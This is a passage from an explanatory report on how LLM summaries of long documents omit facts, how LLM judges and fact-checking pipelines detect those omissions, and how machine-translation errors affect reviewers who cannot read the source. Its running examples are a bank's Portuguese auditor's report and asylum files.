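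The share of errors that are omissions doesn't measure how many facts a product omitted. A product that invents nothing and omits one fact has an omission share of 100%. Anderson and colleagues also report a more useful figure, the share of key elements omitted, using lists that clinical experts had made in advance for each of the 14 simulated consultations. The four commercial products omitted 13% to 19% of those elements, and a free product omitted 34%. Asgari and colleagues' 3.45% is much lower partly because it is a share of all the sentences in the transcript, important or not.

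Products differ greatly in what they omit. Only 35.8% of the key elements were reported correctly by all five products, and 4.3% by none. The other 60% or so appeared correctly in some notes but not others, so a second product's note would often have contained what the first left out.

People omit things too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in each note. In the larger collection, missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies of all grades, though a concise note can legitimately leave some facts out. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters preferred the AI's summary in 25 of 70 cases, and one of its advantages was that it did not omit important information.

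### What long documents add

The emergency notes had a median length of about 800 words, so GPT-4 shortened them to between a third and a quarter of their length. The bank's summary has to be a sixtieth as long as the auditor's report. In Ou and Lapata's court files, the experts' summaries were on average less than a hundredth as long as the source. When a summary is that short, the important facts may not all fit, and the model has to rank them. Clinical omission rates are therefore more likely to understate than overstate omissions from long reports.

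Elaraby and Litman tested eight small, openly available models on Canadian court opinions averaging about 4,400 words. The sentences that carried the legal argument made up less than 8% of the opinions but two thirds of the experts' summaries. The models' summaries omitted 28% to 56% of the facts in the important arguments and misstated only 2% to 6%, depending on the model and on which LLM judged the summaries. They covered the court's conclusions better than its reasons. A summary of an auditor's report might similarly keep the auditors' overall opinion but omit the notes behind the accounts.

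Those models date from 2024, and today's leading ones should do better, but they still trailed human writers in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. The paper tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two others on material that included very long texts and European Union law. Readers rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources. However, readers found GPT's and Claude's summaries more coherent than the human ones, and smooth text gives a reviewer little reason to suspect an omission.

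#### Position

The position bias described earlier also appears in the court opinions. Elaraby and Litman found that the models drew mostly on the beginnings and ends, while the experts' summaries did not. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that every untuned model it tested neglected evidence from the middle.

The effect can be small. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how closely summaries resembled each part of their sources, and only 4% to 8% of the summaries clearly favoured the beginning over the middle. The effect also varies. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found that some models favour the beginning and others the end, and that the pattern shifts with the task and the length of the text. Page 87 is nearly three quarters of the way through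 the auditor's report, so most of these patterns would put it at a disadvantage. But an analyst can't rely on any of them to decide which pages to reread.

#### Merging

Repeated summarising causes further omissions. Suppose a model keeps one running summary of the auditor's report and rewrites it after each of the six chunks, and a minor fact has a 90% chance of surviving each writing. The note on page 87 is in the fifth chunk and must survive two writings, so its chance is 0.9², or 81%. A fact on page 31 is in the second chunk and must survive five, so its chance is 59%. *ConCise* (2026) makes the same argument more generally and proposes adding new conclusions to a list without rewriting the old ones.

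Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured such losses with recent models, though in games rather than documents. The models played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single model played eight rounds of a game and kept its full history. In the other, eight copies of the model played one round each, and each copy passed the next a note of at most 300 characters, based on the previous note and its own round. All six models learned less when passing notes than when keeping the full history.

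Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of earlier rounds, while keeping the 300-character limit. In the stronger models, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the games with the largest losses. Telling the writers to record evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference. Summarising summaries caused most of the damage, far more than the shortness of the notes did.

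The percentages don't transfer to an auditor's report, because its facts are explicit, whereas the hidden rules took several rounds to work out. The mechanism might still apply, because a four-line note about a loan may look minor until somebody compares it with the "other receivables" on page 31, which are in a different chunk.

Summaries can also lose caveats. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that condensed transcripts of Japanese health videos tended to lose conversational hedges, the informal expressions people use to sound less certain. They kept formal expressions of uncertainty more often. The study didn't test repeated merging, but when a partial summary omits a caveat, the remaining statement is too strong, and the next stage works from that distorted version.

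Leaving out a hedge may matter most in asylum files, because applicants hedge in interviews as people do in conversation. If an applicant says "I think it was March, maybe" and the summary gives the date as March, an official who later finds a document dated April may see a contradiction when the applicant was only unsure.

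## Finding omissions by machine

A bank could give a second language model both the auditor's report and the two-page summary, and ask whether the summary leaves out anything important. Unlike the analyst, who sees only the summary, this LLM judge would have all 120 pages of the report in its context window. In tests, though, judges asked this open question mostly do little better than guessing. They do better when they check one fact at a time, but they then need to be given the facts to check.

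### Why "is anything missing?" works badly

Language models have trouble finding missing text even when they are given the complete version for comparison. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a poem, a list of numbers or a set of changes to computer code, and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed. The models had to list the missing lines, which a very simple program can do. Scores out of 100 combined the share of missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were actually missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 and GPT-4o averaged 42.0, although the two versions together came to only about 5,000 tokens.

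Added text was far easier to find than missing text. When the researchers inserted lines about Harry Potter into the poems, the three models they tested scored about 99.5, compared with between 30 and 74 on lines missing from poems.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other parts of its text. Attention can act on an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no position for it to act on. When the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The markers also don't help anyone check a summary, because whoever places them must already know where the gaps are.

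These models date from early 2025, and newer ones probably score higher. But real summaries are harder to check than poems with deleted lines, because the judge must decide what matters as well as find what is missing.

Fox and colleagues tested judges on that harder task, using medical notes. They needed notes that certainly lacked a known fact, so they built them. A model listed the facts in each consultation transcript without seeing the note, and other models audited the list. The researchers repaired the note until it contained the listed facts, then deleted one fact to make a flawed copy. Models from different developers checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed, partly because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place.

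The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a flawed one. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it contains something added or altered. The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5. Eight versions of a judge, all using one GPT model, scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

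In practice nobody has a clean copy for comparison, so the judge must assess each note on its own. The two versions of the judge that gave a yes-or-no answer on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the perfect ones. The best version that gave a score flagged 8.3% of the flawed notes and 6.5% of the perfect ones, a difference small enough to be noise.

### Remedies that failed

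The eight versions of the judge tested three changes that might each have fixed the problem: checking completeness as well as whether the transcript supported the note, giving a score from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or no, and combining eight answers instead of relying on one. Together these changes raised paired discrimination on omissions from 0.50 to 0.63, but single notes remained as hard to judge as before.

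Fox and colleagues also edited the instructions for a judge that their own company uses. The instructions originally stated that omissions are not errors, and deleting that line did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the share of flawed notes the judge flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%, while the share of clean notes it flagged stayed at 12.1%. The researchers then tried an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites the judge's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. Its gains disappeared on consultations it had not used in the search.

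Letting the judge reason at length before answering improved detection of omissions, raising one plain judge's score from 0.57 to 0.67. It also improved detection of added and altered content, so the gap between omissions and these other errors did not close.

With the same open question, a judge running on a Gemini model did better than the main GPT judge, catching 19% to 21% of flawed notes with false alarms on 1% to 4% of clean ones. The GPT judge ran without reasoning, which users can't switch off in the Gemini model, so it isn't clear whether the model or the reasoning explains the better result. The Gemini judge was still worse at detecting omissions, with paired discrimination of at most 0.68, compared with at least 0.95 for added or altered content.

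*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a separate study of medical chatbots, supports the same conclusion. It compared LLM judges' scores with clinicians' verdicts on whether an answer was complete. The probability that a judge scored a complete answer above an incomplete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the judge and the set of questions.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

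The methods that work replace the open question with many closed ones. MED-OMIT, the 2023 method that scores omitted facts by their importance to a diagnosis, already listed the facts in a conversation and checked which ones a note left out. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline on the same idea:

1. A model reads the transcript without the note and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
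2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades each remaining fact as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge gives a separate verdict on whether each fact is fully, partly or not at all in the note, and a further check re-examines those it calls absent.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the auditor's report, the third step would be to check whether the summary mentions a loan to a director's relative. A model can do that by looking for the loan in two pages of English.

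The pipeline caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission (72 of 293) and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the notes without one (3 of 112). When the missing fact was critical, it caught 39.7%. Each flag gives the missing fact and its grade, so a reviewer knows what to look up.

The final rule, which concerns critical facts, accounts for much of this. On a smaller test set, it caught 20.6% of flawed notes, while an average of the same verdicts caught 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms. Scoring each note by the share of facts it covers does little to separate flawed notes from clean ones, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the score. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and flawed ones 92.9%.

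Asking for a separate verdict on each fact helps more than just giving the judge a list of facts. When the researchers gave the plain judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, with a verdict on each fact, reached 0.79 on the same notes.

A single prompt can do the same job as the pipeline. The optimiser wrote it during one of its unsuccessful searches. The prompt instructs the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one, which the judge could not do at the time because it had no allowance for reasoning. When the researchers gave it that allowance, it scored most clean notes at exactly 10 out of 10, so they could flag any note that scored lower. By a majority of three runs, this prompt caught 36.9% of flawed notes and falsely flagged 6.2% of clean ones. It costs about 5 cents a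 note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline, but it gives only a score, so the reviewer must still find what is missing.

The pipeline and the benchmark were built in similar ways, both starting with a list of facts from the transcript, so the pipeline may just be good at recovering the researchers' own list. Fox and colleagues respond that a cruder fact-checking method, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, did about as well in paired discrimination. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best open-question judge disagreed, and the physician sided with the pipeline every time. However, the physician was a co-author, and no outside clinician has judged whether the deleted facts belonged in the notes.

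Fact-by-fact checking is weak at detecting invented statements, because they remove no facts from the note and so barely change the count of covered facts. The pipeline's coverage score reached only 0.66 on added or altered content, below all eight ordinary judges. A bank that used it would need another check for unsupported statements.

The list is also the weak point for long documents. In a blind test on consultations that people had written for the test, the extraction step recovered 646 of the 650 facts the writers had noted. But consultations are short, and an auditor's report contains thousands of facts. A model that must pick the important ones from 120 pages does much the same work as the model that wrote the summary, and may miss page 87 for the same reasons.

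The fact-swapping test from Karkehabadi and colleagues is another way to check a single fact. They change the fact in the source (for example, from "three quarters" to "two thirds") and measure how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the summary's wording. The probability should fall if the summary states the fact, and barely change if it doesn't. On 80 pairs of summaries, the test ranked an omitting summary above a complete one with probability 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative they tried. After they subtracted the effect of merely rewording the source, the figure fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from shared wording, which is a serious drawback when the source is Portuguese and the summary is English.

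### The omission that neither method finds

In 57 of the benchmark's flawed notes, the main statement of a fact is missing but the fact is fully restated elsewhere. For example, a note may omit an allergy from the patient's history but still give it as the reason for choosing a drug. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes. The single prompt flagged four, or 7%, which is about how often it flags clean notes.

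In 55 of 61 such pairs across the whole benchmark, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a doctor who checked only the usual section would miss it. A doctor who read the whole note would find it, so it is fair to question whether such a note is deficient. The problem may matter less in a two-page summary, which rarely states a fact twice. It could matter more in a customer file with set fields, where the field for insider loans might be blank while a comment further down mentions one. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but have not tested this.

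### What the absence of a flag means

Suppose 30 notes in 100 have an omission and a hospital runs the single prompt on all of them. It catches 36.9% of the 30, about 11 notes, and misses the other 19. It also raises false alarms on 6.2% of the 70 complete notes, about four, and leaves 66 alone. The share of unflagged notes that still have an omission is

19 / (19 + 66) ≈ 0.22

Without the check, 30% of notes are flawed. Among notes that the single prompt doesn't flag, 22% are still flawed, and the pipeline would leave 25%, so the absence of a flag is a poor reason to skip the source. A flag is more informative, since about 11 of the 15 notes that the single prompt flags are flawed, and is therefore a good reason to open the source.

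These rates come from notes with one planted error, and they changed a good deal on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had an omission that their earlier census had verified. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of those 87 and 22.4% of the notes in which the census had found nothing. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% of the same two groups. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, since the census probably undercounted omissions.

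After the researchers reset the single prompt's cut-off for the real notes, it caught 32.2%, with false alarms on 5.2%. Anyone adopting such a check would need to set the cut-off using their own documents. The content of the pipeline's flags was more reliable. Of the 45 notes it flagged correctly, 34 had a flag for the exact fact the census had verified.

### Learning what matters from past summaries

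The usefulness of a list of facts depends on how well their importance has been judged. The methods that need the least computation don't assess importance. EmbedKDECheck, from 2025, turns the source and the summary into embeddings and flags parts of the source that have no close counterpart in the summary. It would flag a missing address for the auditors' office as readily as a missing loan. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested their own version of it on their 80 pairs, and it scored 0.501, which is chance level.

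With OmitEHR, Lin and colleagues instead take the judgement of what matters from experts' past work. Clinicians have written summaries of hospital stays for decades, and each one shows what its author thought worth including. The researchers trained a small model on the 5,000 stays for which GPT-5-mini had compared the notes with the clinician's summary. For a new patient, the small model ranks every sentence in the record by how likely a clinician would be to include it. A large language model then checks only the top 100 against the new summary, and the system shows a reviewer any that the summary doesn't cover. This takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. The cost of the language model hardly grows with the length of the record.

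Two clinicians reviewed candidate omissions for 25 hospital stays that Gemini 2.5 Pro had summarised. For each stay they saw the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and ten from a system in which a language model rated the importance of every sentence, without knowing which system had produced each candidate. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates as meaningful omissions, compared with 83 of the other system's 250. Both clinicians confirmed 71 of OmitEHR's candidates and 17 of the other system's. When they rejected one of OmitEHR's candidates, it was usually because the fact was unimportant, not because the summary already contained it.

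The advantage is less certain than it looks from those numbers. OmitEHR and the language model did not differ significantly in how well they ranked the importance of 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled themselves. The review measured how many candidates were real omissions, but not how many omissions the system missed. The average stay had about 580 sentences, more than 200 of them salient by the researchers' definition, and the top 100 contained only about half of the salient ones. Each candidate also came with a short explanation from a language model, which may have swayed the clinicians.

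In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed. If omissions are that common in summaries of long records, flagging whole summaries achieves very little, and reviewers need a list of what is missing. If 96 of every 100 summaries were flawed and the single prompt performed as it did on the benchmark, about 94% of the summaries it didn't flag would still be flawed.

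A bank could train a similar model if it had thousands of old files and its analysts' own summaries of them. The model would learn the analysts' habits along with their judgement. If the analysts seldom mentioned loans to directors' relatives, because such loans are rare or because nobody looked for them, the model would probably rank the note on page 87 low.

### A guarantee for the share of omissions missed

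*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets a limit in advance on the share of omissions that will remain after the reviewer has read everything the system shows. With the methods above, a hospital doesn't know how many will remain.

A language model scores every sentence in the source twice. It answers five times whether the sentence is essential, relevant or not relevant to a summary, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average is the importance score. It also answers five times whether the summary covers the sentence fully, partly or not at all, and the average gives a score for how likely the sentence is to be missing. CARE shows the sentence to the reviewer if

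importance ≥ τ and missing ≥ γ

where τ and γ are two thresholds between 0 and 1. Take the note about the loan and suppose that two answers call it essential, two relevant and one not relevant. Its importance score is then 0.6. If all five answers say that the summary omits it, its missing score is 1. The thresholds that the researchers chose for long hospital discharge records were 0.45 and 0.05, and the note would pass both.

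To choose the thresholds, CARE needs a set of calibration documents whose true omissions somebody has already labelled. The loss for one document is the share of its true omissions that CARE fails to show:

L = (true omissions not shown) / (all true omissions)

If a document has 20 true omissions and CARE shows 17 of them, the loss is 0.15. A document without omissions has a loss of zero.

CARE then tries pairs of thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the most permissive. For each pair, it tests statistically whether the average loss in the whole population of documents could exceed the target, which was 15% in the main experiments. It stops at the first pair that fails. Of the pairs that passed, it uses the one that gives the reviewer the fewest sentences to read.

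CARE guarantees that, with at least 95% probability, the chosen thresholds have an average loss of no more than 15% on new documents. The remaining 5% covers the risk of an unlucky set of calibration documents. CARE needs at least 19 calibration documents because a system with a true average loss of 15% could miss nothing in *n* documents by luck with a probability of up to 0.85ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 19. With fewer documents, CARE shows the reviewer the whole source.

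CARE must set both thresholds together. When the researchers set the importance threshold alone and added a second afterwards, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50%, because the second threshold removed true omissions that the first had let through.

The guarantee rests on assumptions that a bank would have to examine:

- New documents must come from the same population as the calibration documents. Thresholds set on auditors' reports carry no guarantee for trust deeds.
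- The limit applies to the average over many documents, and a single document can do much worse.
- "True omission" means whatever the labels say. In the experiments GPT-5 supplied the labels, using summaries written by people as a guide to importance. When two clinicians labelled a small sample of consultations themselves, the loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

The method also weights all omissions equally, so missing the loan would count no more than missing any other sentence that belongs in the summary. Bedi and colleagues note that the method could weight omissions by severity, but they had no validated weights.

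CARE kept its average loss below 15% on all five kinds of document the researchers tried. The price was the amount of text the reviewer has to read:

| Source | Average sentences in the source | Share shown to the reviewer | Average loss | Documents with at least one omission not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 26.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Consultation transcripts | 52 | 29.3% | 5.7% | 11.9% |
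| Notes from a hospital stay | 115 | 62.0% | 10.4% | 63.0% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 72.2% | 7.4% | 55.9% |
| Long discharge records | 359 | 65.7% | 9.1% | 93.6% |

On the long discharge records, a doctor would have to read a list of 236 of the 359 sentences, and in 94% of records at least one omission would still be missing from the list. The list is this long partly because the coverage threshold of 0.05 excludes a sentence only if it is marked as fully covered in all five answers. About a fifth of the listed sentences also repeat something already on the list, because hospital staff copy text from one note to the next. If the analyst had to read the same proportion of the auditor's report as the doctor does of the records, she would read about 79 of its 120 pages, so she might as well read the whole report.

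CARE uses a separate, third threshold for unsupported statements, and this leaves much less text to check. It flagged 8% to 24% of the sentences in the summaries and caught 83% to 95% of those that GPT-5 had labelled unsupported.

### Whether the flags help a reviewer

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques.

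Bedi and colleagues tested CARE in a small study. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, 75 reviews in all, and marked the important source sentences missing from the summary. They could see CARE's flags in 37 of the reviews, chosen at random. Coverage of the true omissions was 50.4% without the flags and 79.0% with them, and reviews took about 11 minutes either way.

The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE flagged, whether or not the clinician noticed it. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They marked only about half of the sentences that CARE flagged, and fewer than one in five flags identified a true omission. All three clinicians also co-wrote the paper, and they used an earlier version of CARE with different flags.

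The clinicians also edited each summary after reviewing it. In the 70 edited summaries that GPT-5 relabelled, the omission rate was about 12 percentage points lower than before editing, and the drop was the same with or without the flags.

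## Translation and the reviewer who cannot read the original

Clinicians who see one of CARE's flags can read the flagged sentence in the record and judge it for themselves, but a bank analyst who reads no Portuguese can't do this with the auditor's Portuguese report. If a flag points her to four lines on page 87, she needs a machine translation to read them, so she depends on the translation both for the facts and for checking them.

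Translation errors fall into two broad groups. An accuracy error changes, adds or drops some of the source's meaning, while a fluency error is bad writing in the target language. "The loan bear no interest" is a fluency error, and the analyst can see it without knowing Portuguese. If the loan bears no interest, the translation "The loan bears interest" is an accuracy error in a grammatical English sentence. Older translation software often produced broken sentences where it had mishandled the source, which warned the reader. Language models write fluent sentences even when they get the meaning wrong.

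### How translators grade errors

The standard scheme for grading translations is Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. Professional translators mark the words that are wrong and give each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity, major or minor (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). A formula then adds up penalties based on both. The weights vary from user to user, but a common set takes off 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors.

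Suppose a correct translation of the note on page 87 includes these two sentences: "The company has lent €1,250,000 to a relative of a director. The loan bears no interest and is not secured." A model writes: "The company has lent €1,250,000 to a relative of an administrator. The loan bears no interest, and is secured." A translator might grade it like this:

| Error | Category | Severity | Penalty |
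|---|---|---|---|
| "secured" for "not secured" | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| "administrator" for "director" | Terminology | Minor | 1 |
| Unneeded comma after "interest" | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

The Portuguese word *administrador* here means a member of the company's board. In English, an administrator is an office worker or, in British insolvency law, a person who takes over a failing company. A translator who doesn't know the bank's purpose could easily call the slip minor, but the loan matters to the bank mainly because the money went to a board member's family.

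The analyst needs the list of errors more than the total score, which can mislead in another way. She could safely rely on a translation with seven clumsy but accurate phrases, yet it would lose 7 points and rank below this one.

### How good the best systems are

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the main public comparison of translation systems. Its 2025 round covered 60 systems, and people graded the stronger ones on 16 language pairs. The graders used MQM for two pairs and a simpler scheme for the other 14, in which they marked major and minor errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100.

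Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs, and in 10 of those it equalled or beat the professional human translation. The human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that had one. Kocmi and colleagues note that these translations were not necessarily checked as thoroughly as a sworn translation would be. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) regraded part of the 2024 round and also found systems ahead of the human translation on accuracy. It also found that the order of the systems changed with the grading scheme, so small differences in rank mean little.

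The results were much less even for languages with fewer speakers or less training data. These are average scores for translations out of English:

| Into | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 87.9 | 85.6 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | not graded | 7.7 |

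Each language had its own graders, so scores are best compared within a row. The choice among the three models hardly mattered for Ukrainian, but for Icelandic the best scored 30 points higher than the worst. Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, scored well despite being one of the two languages with the least data in the test. The Maasai results were largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. Even the human translation into Maasai scored below 10, and the graders agreed very little, so the Maasai scores may reflect the grading as much as the systems.

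WMT (2026) listed 23 translation directions for its 2026 round, including new ones into Northern Sámi and Ligurian. It also planned to have graders compare several translations side by side, and encouraged its human translators to start from machine output and correct it.

Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on the company's own translation models, includes LLM judges' scores for this year's leading models on most of the WMT26 test set. GPT-6.1 Sol got 89.5 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 got 89.2 and Gemini 4 Argon got 87.1. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 92.6, but it was also one of the two judges. The other judge, built on an open OpenAI model, put DeepSeek level with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and scored all the models named here between 79 and 84.

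The gap between languages seems to have narrowed for the strongest models. On a set of single sentences, Opus 5.5 scored 95.1 when translating between English and 64 lower-resource languages, the same as between English and 31 better-covered ones. A small Google model, Gemma4-E2B, scored 84.9 on the better-covered languages and 59.1 on the lower-resource ones. An asylum office that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps for confidentiality, can't assume that the strongest models' results apply to the one it uses.

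#### What carries over to a long report

None of WMT's language pairs in 2025 or 2026 has English as the target language. Models generally write English better than other languages, so the bank's Portuguese report may be an easier case than most of these. In other respects it is harder. The 2025 texts included no company accounts or court orders. They were mainly news, social media posts, stories and transcribed speech, which the organisers chose partly so that graders would not need subject expertise.

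The longest texts were chapters of amateur fiction of about 5,000 words, perhaps a seventh as long as the auditor's report. They got the highest scores of any type of text, but the organisers had picked the hardest examples of news, speech and social media and had too few stories to do the same. For the two language pairs graded with MQM, each document or extract had at most 12 source sentences. Graders working on texts that short can't check whether a term on page 31 is translated the same way on page 87.

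Speech got the lowest scores, probably because the systems mostly worked from automatic transcripts with errors in them. The best system's translations into Estonian averaged 71.0 for speech and 96.8 for fiction. Scanned documents may cause similar problems, because software must first recognise the letters. In a test of that kind, *Hy-MT3* reports scores of 52.0 out of 100 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 45.7 for Tencent's best model, though the scale differs from the other tests, so the scores can't be compared directly. Asylum files are full of photographed identity papers and police summonses, and officials should probably trust translations of these least.

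### Errors that matter in casework and due diligence

Tencent's judges also counted errors by type in 5,000 samples of real-world text. They found a mistranslation in 31.8% of the translations by Tencent's best new model, a terminology error in 17.9% and an omission or addition in 5.5%. The figures for the previous version were 56.0%, 28.3% and 21.2%, so omissions and additions fell by the largest proportion. Many of the remaining errors must have been slight, since only 2.2% of the new model's translations scored below 60 out of 100. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 scored only about a point higher than Tencent's model on the same samples, so mistranslations are probably not rare in their output either.

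These categories are too coarse for a reviewer who needs to know which facts are at risk. A lost negation is among the worst errors because it reverses a fact and the translation shows no sign of it. "He did not see who fired the shots" becomes "He saw who fired the shots", and either sentence can fit the rest of an interview. An official might then ask why the applicant never named the gunman.

A translation can also confuse who did what to whom. In Portuguese, a loan *concedido a um familiar* went to a relative, and a loan *concedido por um familiar* came from one. If the model mistakes the first for the second, a company that lent money to a relative becomes the borrower, and a warning sign looks like ordinary family support for a business. Turkish and Persian use one word for "he" and "she", so a model translating into English has to choose between them. If it chooses wrongly, the applicant's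 sister may become a brother halfway through the story. Kocmi and colleagues report that leading systems still struggled with gender in some language pairs.

Dates and amounts can be mistranslated even when they are written in digits, because conventions differ. In Portuguese, 1.250 means one thousand two hundred and fifty. In Portugal a *bilião* is a million million, a thousand times an English billion. Afghan papers often give years in the solar Islamic calendar, in which 1402 ran from March 2023 to March 2024. A model that converts the year without the month can be a year off, and a one-year discrepancy can damage an applicant's credibility.

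Some legal terms have no equivalent in the target language. An *aval* is a guarantee that somebody signs on a bill or promissory note, and it generally binds that person even if the underlying debt proves void. The natural English translation is "guarantee", but a guarantee usually creates a weaker obligation. A careful translator would keep the foreign word and explain it. When WMT (2025) announced a separate contest on terminology, it described translation in science, finance and law as "far from being solved", in contrast to near-human quality on general texts in well-resourced languages. Newer scores from Tencent look better. GPT-6.1 Sol got 91.9 for finance and 93.7 for law, against 92.5 overall, but the judges had no expert translation to compare with.

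Translation can lose a name entirely. Tencent's older model mistook a Chinese person's name, Xia Yuyu, for ordinary words and translated it as "the summer rains". The result was a fluent sentence about rain that touched the hearts of countless people, and a search for "Xia" in the English text would have found nothing. More often, a name survives in several spellings. A model that translates a file in pieces can render the same Arabic name as Mohammed, Muhammad or Mohamed, so one man may look like two. Deciding whether two spellings belong to one person is a separate problem, which is especially prominent in customer profiles.

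Omissions range from one word to whole pages. Tencent's older model dropped the word "exhibition" from a headline about an "exhibition victory" in ice hockey, which made a friendly match look like an ordinary win. The analyst can catch some larger gaps without knowing any Portuguese by counting the numbered notes and headings in both versions and comparing the figures. She'll notice if the translation jumps from note 22 to note 24, but she'll miss a clause dropped from the middle of note 23 unless it contained a number.

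A model is also more likely to translate terms inconsistently in a long document. Output limits may split a full translation of the auditor's report across several responses, and the model may translate the same phrase differently in each. If the same Portuguese words become "other receivables" on page 31 and "sundry debtors" on page 87, the analyst has no reason to connect the loan with the sum in the balance sheet.

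Giving the model a glossary should help, though models follow a single instruction better than several at once. In Tencent's test of translation instructions, which included glossaries and layout rules, Opus 5.5 scored 87.4 on single instructions and 75.5 on combined ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.7 and 84.8.

### Translating first or summarising directly

A bank can have the whole report translated and then summarise the English, or have a model read the Portuguese and write an English summary directly. Translating first adds a step that can introduce factual errors into the text being summarised.

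In the loan example, the translation turns "a relative of a director" into "a relative of an administrator". The English now appears to describe a modest loan to an office worker's family, so the model that summarises it leaves the loan out. The omission also hides the mistranslation from the analyst, because the two-page summary doesn't contain the word "administrator".

Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose the translation gets "director" right nine times in ten, and the summary includes the loan 60% of the time when it does. The analyst then reads about a loan to a director's relative with a probability of

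0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

If the model could pick out important facts as well from Portuguese as from English, summarising directly would give her the full 60%. If it were worse at judging importance in Portuguese and included the loan only half the time, translating first would be slightly better. So summarising directly should work better for languages the model handles nearly as well as English, and translating first could work better for others.

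The limited evidence favours summarising a document directly over translating it first, even for languages with little data. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) compared methods on articles in Amharic, Sorani Kurdish and Haitian Creole. In one method, two models each translated an article, summarised it in two sentences and translated the summary back. The better of the two scored 15.3, 13.6 and 14.6 in the three languages on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference summary. The best model that summarised without translating scored 21.8, 21.9 and 20.5.

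The experiment used two translations, whereas the bank needs only one. The second translation could change a summary's wording, and so its ROUGE-L score, without changing any facts. On BERTScore, which compares meaning through embeddings, the gaps were only 1.1 to 2.2 points. The best direct result may also have come from a stronger model, in which case the order of the steps doesn't explain all of the difference. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2025), which covered 30 languages and included summarising across languages, reports substantial variation between tasks and between languages. A bank would do well to try both routes on a few of its own documents.

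The choice of route affects what the analyst can consult as well as how accurate the summary is. A direct summary leaves her with two pages of English and 120 pages she can't read. With a full translation, she can search for "loan", follow a reference to note 23 and put specific questions to a colleague. The bank can also have a model summarise directly from the Portuguese and keep a full translation for consultation, so that an error in the translation can't remove anything from the summary.

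### Checks for a reviewer without the language

#### Back-translation

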